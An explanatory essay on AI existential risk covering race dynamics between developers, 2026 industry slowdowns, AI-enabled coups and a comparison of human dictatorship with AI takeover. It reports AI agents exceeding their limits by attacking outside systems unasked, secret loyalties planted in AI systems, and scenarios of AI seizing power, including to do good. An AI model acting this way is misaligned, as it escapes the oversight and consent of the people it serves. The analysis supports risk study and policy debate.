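Kulveit and colleagues claim that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe because it would affect the whole world and people could not reverse it. In the past, a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because it needed people to run it, but an automated system could go on without them. They also claim that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources, which a machine economy could put to other uses.

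This need not contradict Greenblatt's point that keeping humans alive would take very little of AI systems' resources, because he was counting everything those systems might eventually control. The land, water and air that people need are a large part of what is available on Earth, so people would be in most danger while industry was still confined to the planet.

Kulveit and colleagues would count gradual disempowerment as an enormous loss of potential even if nobody died and living standards never fell below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. Measured by deaths or by the welfare of people alive at the time, this outcome might not be bad at all. Its severity then depends on what happens to the rest of the future. If nearly all economic activity went into calculations that benefit nobody, almost all of that future's value would be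 lost. But if the machines built a civilisation full of happy conscious beings, or wisely carried out what people would have chosen, a person who doesn't value human control for its own sake might see little loss.

Estimates of the probability vary widely. The paper itself gives none, but it quotes Critch, who in 2024 put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50%. He expected the last deaths most likely in the 2040s. In 2021 he had put the chance of a similar process at 10% or more. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* includes a guess that harms of this kind are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Someone who agreed and gave a misalignment catastrophe a 20% chance would put gradual disempowerment at 2%.

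## Racing between AI developers as a cause of misalignment

Competition between AI developers may cause part of the risk from misalignment, because developers who fear losing a race have less time to check whether their systems pursue the intended goals. Suppose a forecaster gives a misalignment catastrophe a 20% chance and gradual disempowerment through competition 2%, but thinks the 20% would fall to 5% if developers could take as long as they liked. The race then accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points, even though the two estimates seem to rank competition as the smaller danger.

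*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes several ways a race could lead to misaligned AI. A race would probably shorten the time available for alignment research and divert resources from it. The United States and China would find it harder to cooperate on safety, and secrecy would make it harder for the public to debate the risks. Officials might also tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival.

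Nobody has measured how much racing adds to the risk of misalignment. Researchers have built simple models of the race, and the leading AI companies provided some real-world evidence in 2026 when they argued publicly about slowing down.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can speed up by taking fewer precautions. The model has five quantities:

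- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- *s* is a team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is the hostility between teams. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

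The team with the highest score, its capability *c* minus its level of precautions *s*, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no disaster, so each team's expected value is 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51%. This raises its expected value by about 0.01, while the added risk of disaster lowers it by only half as much, because that risk matters only if the team wins.

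The other team has the same reason to cut safety, and both continue until their safety level is 0.5. At that point, a team that cuts a further 0.01 gains 0.005 and loses 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In this multipolar trap, the chance of disaster is 50% and each team can expect only 0.25.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three levels of knowledge. In the formulas, *x* is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead in capability over the second-best team. Safety levels can't exceed 1.

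| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if µ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup>/((*n* + 1)µ<sup>*n*</sup>) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ < *e*; otherwise add (µ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ<sup>*n*</sup>) to this |

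The next table applies these formulas to the two-team example and changes one quantity at a time.

| | Nobody's capability known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Hostility of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ of 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More hostility always makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With hostility at 0.5 and µ, the importance of capability, at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and the winner among five is less likely to be weak.

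Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. At a hostility of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 0.2, which gives an 80% chance of disaster.

### What the model leaves out

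In this model, a team without rivals would choose total safety, which always works, so all the risk comes from the race. Real developers don't know how to make a very advanced AI safe, so even a careful team without rivals could build a misaligned one. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how much of the forecaster's 20% would remain if the race ended.

The model also treats the race as a single event, but companies release one system after another and can learn from accidents and react to their rivals. Armstrong and colleagues mention other simplifications, such as giving every pair of teams the same hostility and assuming that teams know a capability either exactly or not at all. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some work on alignment makes a product more useful.

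Two papers from 2026 suggest that a race can have more than one stable result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* includes a game in which two players each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players can expect 59 points each. An unsafe player facing a safe one can expect 121.6 if no disaster occurs, and the safe player gets 5.4. Two unsafe players can expect 68 each if no disaster occurs.

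If the chance of disaster is below about 52%, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Above 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria. At 70%, for instance, each player does best by matching the other. Against a safe opponent, a player can expect 59 points from being safe and about 36 from being unsafe. Against an unsafe opponent, the player can expect only 5.4 points from being safe and about 20 from being unsafe.

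*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at its own pace. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond what that research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. Faster safety research makes a race less likely, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule one out.

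These thresholds depend on invented payoffs, so the 52% figure doesn't apply to real companies. The more useful general result is that if both outcomes are stable, companies may be racing mainly because each expects the others to. Credible evidence that a rival is slowing down could then change what they do.

### Restraint and pressure in 2026

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk. In February 2026, the company dropped the policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. One would expect this from the race model, but the rest of the year was more mixed.

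OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced work after its AI agents acted outside their limits. In August, it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and later said that doing so had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. On 30 November, it was still unclear whether the second pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

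Between the two pauses, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that rival companies might agree on a voluntary pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that getting them all to agree could be difficult.

A letter in July called for "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

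He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed with the goal and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

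On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. He said the wait might become longer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). He wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

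OpenAI published its own proposals the same day, calling for limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence and for common standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies had acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

Other companies kept going. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan. The same account quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

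These pauses are consistent with the race model, in which teams also take some precautions. A better test is whether companies take as much care as they think necessary. Anthropic's 14-day delay is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Competition probably explains part of that gap, though he also calls the shorter delay an experiment. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint because they followed security failures, whereas Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

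The companies also had commercial reasons to look responsible. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto mentions sceptics who read the September essay as marketing. But a delay that loses a company part of its lead is more convincing evidence of responsibility than an essay.

A law could impose the same wait on every American developer. Congress had largely failed to act by the end of November, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought this might change when Democrats took control of both chambers in January. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further and had a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

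### Can companies trust each other's restraint?

OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). If companies are racing partly because each assumes the others won't slow down, outside evaluators could help by confirming when a rival has done so.

Evaluators would mainly report on precautions, so Armstrong and colleagues' result about teams knowing each other's capabilities does not necessarily count against them. OpenAI also plans to publish its models' progress in "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. That would reveal capability, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model could make a close race more dangerous. The figures would also be hard to use for enforcement. Webtekno reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that companies' scores are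 difficult to compare, and that outsiders can't check the figures because they come from OpenAI's own code.

Evaluators may also see less than the companies promised. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but withheld full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei has long argued that competition can also reward caution, which he calls a "race to the top". He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when new employees chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, the company asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually become more interested in the practice. In the race model, a safer team would gain capability by attracting better staff, so precautions would reduce its lead by less.

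He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. Recruitment can make a practice common if companies can adopt it with little sacrifice. Companies are less likely to accept a long delay to attract recruits, because employees and investors also want to be at the company that wins.

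### What a slowdown would cost

A slowdown would also postpone whatever good AI can do. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when society should continue rapid AI progress despite a risk of extinction, and when it should stop.

In the simpler of his models, a planner decides how many years, *T*, to use AI. Each year raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a risk δ of extinction. The planner chooses the *T* that gives the largest value of

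exp(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*<sub>0</sub> exp(*gT*))

The first part is the chance that humanity survives *T* years of AI. The second is the well-being, *u*, that people get from consumption after those years, if consumption starts at *c*<sub>0</sub>. In the example, Jones assumes 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and values a year of life at about six times a person's yearly consumption.

In the first year, AI adds 10% to consumption. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% risk of losing it is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and the planner goes ahead. As people become richer, their lives become more valuable compared with extra consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the risk is then equivalent to losing 10% of consumption, as much as AI adds.

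When that happens depends on how much well-being people get from additional money.

| What each doubling of income adds to well-being | Years of AI use | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the last doubling (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4.4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2.4% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption declines faster as people get richer, the planner stops when the total risk is a few per cent. Two people who agree on the growth rate and the danger could therefore disagree about whether to continue, only because they differ on how much a very rich person gains from becoming richer.

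Longer lives strengthen the case for using AI, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra goods. If AI would extend everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 80, someone who counted only the expected life years of people now alive would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate extinction. Also counting the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in Bostrom's estimate would reduce the acceptable risk to almost zero, unless AI improved those lives too.

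Jones's calculation is a better argument against giving up AI than against slowing it down. The planner in his model loses the remaining growth by stopping AI, whereas a six-week delay only postpones that growth. An extension of his model for effective altruists, also titled *The AI Dilemma*, addresses pauses directly. After a correction to its code in August 2025, some pauses turned out to be optimal.

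The model also takes the yearly risk as given. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks developers can change the odds. If they can, Jones's valuation supports spending a great deal on safety. A person with 40 years left to live would give up as much as 2.4 years' consumption to avoid a 1% risk of death (1% × 40 × 6). Jones took up the question in a 2025 paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (listed in Jones 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*).

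The most important difference from competition is that Jones's planner decides for everyone. In the two-team race, both teams would prefer total safety for everyone, but they end up with a 50% chance of disaster. Even if a planner would accept a 4% risk for faster growth, this wouldn't justify the risk that rival companies create when each fears coming second.

### Handing the lead to someone else

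A developer that slows down when others don't could make things worse if a less careful developer wins as a result. Suppose a careful company has a single rival, which has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it finishes first. If the careful company hurries, it has a 60% chance of finishing first and, if it does, an 8% chance of causing a disaster. If it takes its time, those figures fall to 40% and 2%. The total chance of disaster is 12.8% either way, so slowing down would be the riskier choice if it reduced the company's chance of winning any further.

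| Rival's risk if it wins | Total risk if the careful company hurries | Total risk if it takes its time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| 20%, falling to 15% if the careful company slows down | 12.8% | 9.8% |

At 20%, the company's caution makes no difference to the total risk, and against a more reckless rival, it increases that risk. Slowing down is clearly better if the rival responds by taking more care too. The race model has a similar problem. When two teams know only their own capability and µ is 1, the risk is still about one in three as hostility approaches zero, because a weak team that took more care could lose to an even weaker one that took less.

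Amodei accepts part of this argument. He considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He therefore calls for a slowdown while supporting restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express explains in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, which would leave more room for caution. In the race model with public capabilities, a larger lead makes the winner safer. But the chip restrictions could increase hostility, which makes any close race more dangerous.

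Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. Mergers reduce the number of teams but leave fewer people in control of the result. In the Freedom Bunker account, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes a related objection to Amodei's plan. He argues that rules for frontier companies would let existing ones shut out newcomers, and that Amodei doesn't consider how to align the officials who would control the off switch.

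In September, Altman warned that people could lose control to AI or that power could end up with one person or company. The race model covers only the loss of control. In the model, merging all the teams would reduce the risk to zero, but only because any working AI counts as a success, whatever its owners do with it.

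## A human dictatorship compared with an AI takeover

Many remedies for unchecked competition, such as a merged AI project, a world government or Alexander's single benevolent ruler, put more power in fewer hands. Whoever held that power could use AI to rule everyone else, and some researchers think such a dictatorship could be worse than an AI takeover.

### How a few people could seize power

Dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders or leak plans. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could end this dependence once it surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think that leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such coups, and that these coups could succeed even in established democracies.

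A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that they worked normally for the government until that person told them to act. A few officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and build up their power until they were ready to seize control. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson also describes a private group that builds its own AI-controlled army, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

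A plot with fewer accomplices is also easier to hide. Suppose a coup needs 100 people and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 13%. If AI systems replace all but five of those people, that chance rises to about 90%.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects check their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. This would make power harder to seize, but it conflicts with the advice to merge rival projects, because independent suppliers have more reason to race.

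### Why past dictatorships ended

A coup would destroy much of the long-run future only if the new regime lasted. The economist Bryan Caplan examined this possibility in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers, using an all-embracing ideology, a single party and police terror. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan thinks the rulers needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power.

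The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, and Caplan asks on Econlib (2005) whether that was inevitable or lucky. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's government after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan blames the Soviet collapse on half-hearted successors. He writes on Econlib (2010) that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

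To last, a regime therefore needs successors who believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it must either let its future leaders learn from them, which weakens their belief, or fall behind. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the problem of succession and any movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries.

AI might help a totalitarian regime last. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, suggests that a regime could build its ideology and aims into a lasting AI system. AI could also help it find dissidents and defeat foreign rivals. Clare still thinks it unlikely that a single totalitarian power would dominate the world.

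Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). That averages about 0.005% a year. He admitted that the estimate involved guesswork, and he made it long before today's AI existed. He also feared that exaggerated worries about other catastrophes would persuade people to create a world government, a concern that applies directly to Alexander's plan.

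One of his readers thought a carefully designed world constitution would be safer than an empire that arose by conquest, partly because a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. Another replied that governments already ignore their constitutions, and that people who disliked a world government would have nowhere to go. Caplan's historical examples can't settle this disagreement because every regime he discusses had rivals.

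### The case that a human would be worse

Davidson compares the two takeovers in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He starts by comparing the average human with the average AI system. Evolution favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still often rewards such selfishness. Developers reward AI systems for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can monitor them much more closely than any society monitors its members. Davidson therefore expects a typical AI to have better values than a typical person.

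The comparison has to be between the people and the AI systems that would seize control of the world, because a typical person doesn't do that and a typical AI might not either. Davidson is less certain about AI values than about human values, so the worst AI systems could be much worse than the worst people.

Suppose we score values from −10 to 10, using invented numbers. Of 100 people, 90 score 2 and 10 score −3, for an average of 1.5. Of 100 AI systems, 90 score 6 and 10 score −8, for an average of 4.6. If only those with negative scores seize power, the AI ruler has worse values (−8) than the human ruler (−3), even though the average AI scores higher than the average person.

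Davidson thinks this is too harsh on AI, because a takeover doesn't require bad values. Developers try to give a system good values and to make it accept correction, and they could largely succeed at the first but fail at the second. The resulting AI might take over to do good. In the example, if at least 36% of the AI systems that seized power came from the group that scores 6, their average score would be higher than the human's −3.

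The human who takes over could also be much worse than −3. Davidson expects such people to have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, a readiness to manipulate others and a lack of empathy. They might enjoy cruelty or want revenge, while an AI with strange goals would have neither motive. He allows that a ruler with no rivals and enormous wealth would have less reason to mistreat people. Caplan's history makes that less reassuring. If past regimes did most of their killing to remake society, a more secure ruler could keep killing for the same reason.

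Davidson also expects that an AI capable of taking over the world would avoid very damaging mistakes, such as mishandling threats from other powerful agents. A human ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human dictatorship. His main reason for doubt is that developers may train future AI mostly on automated tasks, such as programming, and reward it for finishing them. The AI could then acquire drives to make constant progress and to avoid anything the task doesn't require, and an AI with those drives might fill the future with something almost worthless. Davidson thinks some kindness would survive the training, however.

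### What critics answered

Several critics of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI risk researchers write, thought its argument depended on how hard alignment is. One accepted the argument for a world where alignment is easy, but doubted that we live in one because developers were already moving towards training that rewards results. Another argued, as Christiano had about influence-seeking systems, that we could learn nothing from an AI's good behaviour in training about what it would do with absolute power.

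This is a serious problem for Davidson, because his first step relies on how pleasant AI systems were in early 2025. OpenAI's agents later attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, which is another reason not to extrapolate from pleasant conversations. But an AI that breaks rules to finish a task doesn't necessarily have bad values about everything else.

Davidson had also claimed that an AI would care about things humans can understand. A critic replied that AI systems often learn goals their trainers didn't intend. A third person objected that this is evidence about whether an AI will care about what it is told to, not about whether its goals can be expressed in human terms. The critic accepted this, and said researchers can usually work out what a simple system has learned, as with one that learned to identify rulers in images instead of tumours. He expected the goals of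 more complex systems to be harder to interpret, but admitted he knew of no strong evidence for this.

The same critic thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a human dictatorship to cause extinction, since almost no competent human wants everyone dead, and most of what people want, including to be admired or feared, requires other people. The opposing view was that past conquerors spared people because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred. That would be more deaths than Greenblatt's average for an AI takeover, which was about half of everyone alive.

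Even then, the critic considered extinction far worse, because survivors might one day escape the dictatorship. A human ruler can die or have a change of heart. This is the best argument for preferring a human dictator, but it is weaker if Caplan is right about technology. Another participant observed that a dictator with a superintelligence would ask it how to make his power permanent.

Another objection was that dictators care intensely about the people around them but rarely about other galaxies. Because the universe is so large, most of the future might go well even under a dictator who ruined life near Earth. But a dictator who wanted to live as long as possible might claim all the matter he could reach as a store of energy.

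### Would a future run by misaligned AI be worth anything?

In a 2018 essay, Christiano asked which misaligned AI systems would make good successors to humanity. Some people feel we should be as glad for AI systems as for our children, whatever the systems choose to do. Christiano thought it was equally realistic to compare AI to a company, and imagined an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe pursuing its own strange version of profit.

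Christiano didn't think every misaligned AI would be worthless, though. In a deliberately implausible example, researchers simulate Earth until a new civilisation evolves, then show it the real world and hand over control. They could do this only if the civilisation was "nice", meaning that it would do the same for another civilisation if its own survival were at risk. One critic thought predicting how aliens would behave might be as hard as alignment. In the discussion, Christiano said that a successor's goals matter much more than its experiences, because the goals determine what happens to everything else.

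In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that an AI with an odd goal could still be conscious and enjoy achieving it, as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch. A universe of contented paperclip makers could therefore be valuable to a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible regardless of whose it is. *The standard case for delaying AI* adds that an asteroid could end all complex life on Earth, whereas intelligent beings would still exist after an AI takeover.

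One objection is that the AI systems might have no experiences, as in Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children". Barnett answers that consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which AI could share. These points make conscious AI plausible, but the theories remain unproven, and the evidence from octopuses and humans may not extend to AI because both are animals with nervous systems.

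Misaligned AI might also pursue goals that have no value. Barnett replies that few humans are utilitarians either. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families, so any happy AI minds would be a by-product of the economy, much as they would be under misaligned AI. He also thinks AI systems would probably share many human moral ideas, because they learn from human writing.

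Even a few people who deliberately created good lives could change this comparison. Suppose resources spent on creating good lives produce 1,000 times as much well-being as resources spent on ordinary production. If humans devoted 1% of their resources to this and misaligned AI systems devoted none, the future run by humans would contain about 11 times as much well-being. If the AI systems also devoted 1%, the two futures would contain the same amount. Some humans want to spend resources this way, but nobody knows whether misaligned AI systems would.

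Barnett concludes that alignment may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, but he still favours it because an aligned AI would keep existing people alive and make them better off. He also expects, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, that misaligned AI systems will seek legal rights and trade with humans instead of overthrowing them. That is a reason to think a takeover is less likely, but not that it would be less severe, since an AI that seized power would have rejected trade.

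### How the ranking depends on the assumptions

The next table uses invented values, with a free and flourishing civilisation worth 100 and an empty universe worth 0. Suffering can make a future worth less than 0. In the starting case, a human dictatorship has a 20% chance of eventually giving way to a flourishing civilisation, and is worth 10 if it doesn't. An AI that takes over has a 30% chance of having broadly good goals, which would make the future worth 60. Otherwise, the future is worth 0. Each other row changes one assumption.

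| Assumption | Human dictatorship | AI takeover | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 28 | 18 | AI |
| The AI has a 60% chance of good goals | 28 | 36 | Human |
| The dictatorship can never end | 10 | 18 | Human |
| The ruler is cruel, so permanent rule is worth −20 | 4 | 18 | Human |
| The ruler leaves distant galaxies free, so permanent rule is worth 50 | 60 | 18 | AI |
| AI systems with strange goals are conscious and content, so their future is worth 30 | 28 | 39 | Human |
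| The AI's future contains no conscious beings | 28 | 0 | AI |

The possibility of recovery accounts for 18 of the dictatorship's 28 points in the starting case. If the dictatorship's chance of ending fell below about 9%, it would be worse than the AI takeover, even if its ruler were no crueller. Someone who thinks AI would make a regime permanent therefore has much less reason to prefer a human ruler.

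A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* noted that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to control those systems. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves. Better alignment would prevent that, but it would also give would-be dictators the obedient AI they need. So even if alignment succeeded, it would still be necessary to check AI systems for secret loyalties and divide control over them.

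## An experiment with sceptical and worried forecasters

The comparison of a dictatorship with an AI takeover used invented values because nobody has measured either outcome, but researchers can ask informed people how likely such outcomes are. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, did this in 2022 and 2023. In the second study, sceptics and worried experts gave estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe this century that differed more than a hundredfold. Their estimates were much closer when the researchers included milder outcomes and extended the period to a thousand years.

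### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. They forecast several dangers, discussed them in teams, and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. A "catastrophe" meant that at least 10% of humanity died within five years. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median forecasts for AI:

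| Caused by AI before 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts were more pessimistic about the other dangers too, but the gap was widest for AI. Months of discussion barely reduced it. Some critics thought this was because many participants had never come across the main arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them.

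### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and the journal *Risk Analysis* published their article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants were worried experts, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of these experts.

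The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's views. By the end, each group could describe the other's main arguments well.

This time the main question was about an "existential catastrophe", which was strictly defined. Either humanity had to go extinct, or one of two conditions had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years: a population below 1 million, or annual world economic output below $1 trillion (about 1% of today's).

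| Existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the worried experts' median forecast. The median of the 11 forecasts was the same person's answer before and after. That person went from 25% to 20% because the public reaction to AI in early 2023 had been more serious than expected. Six of the worried experts lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave political or regulatory responses as the reason.

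Much of the remaining disagreement was about which outcome needs a special explanation. Sceptics thought extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, while worried experts thought survival would require a series of things to go right. If extinction needs four steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 6%. If survival needs three such steps, each with a 70% chance, the probability of extinction is about 66%. Both calculations are correct, so the participants could follow each other's reasoning without changing their minds.

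In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that worried experts have to use complicated arguments because they are predicting something that has never happened. Another said this was probably true, but that a complicated argument is probably not good enough if it doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records. That reply would be stronger if superforecasters had earned their reputation on similar questions, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions that could be settled within two years.

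### Milder outcomes and a longer horizon

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also surveyed both groups about a wider range of outcomes. Besides extinction, they counted two others as bad:

- The human population falls below half its 2023 level.
- Average well-being falls below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, on which people rate their own lives. The world average is now around 5.5, and only the least happy countries, such as Afghanistan, score below 4.

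The outcomes counted only if AI caused them, through misuse, an accident or the AI's own intentions. Sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that at least one would happen within a thousand years, and worried experts gave 40%.

These figures are much closer together than 0.12% and 20%, but the researchers had changed both the outcomes and the period. The forecasts for separate periods show roughly how each change affected the gap.

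| What counts | Period | Sceptics | Worried experts | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | Before 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points | 167 |
| Any of the bad outcomes | Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 points | 4.6 |
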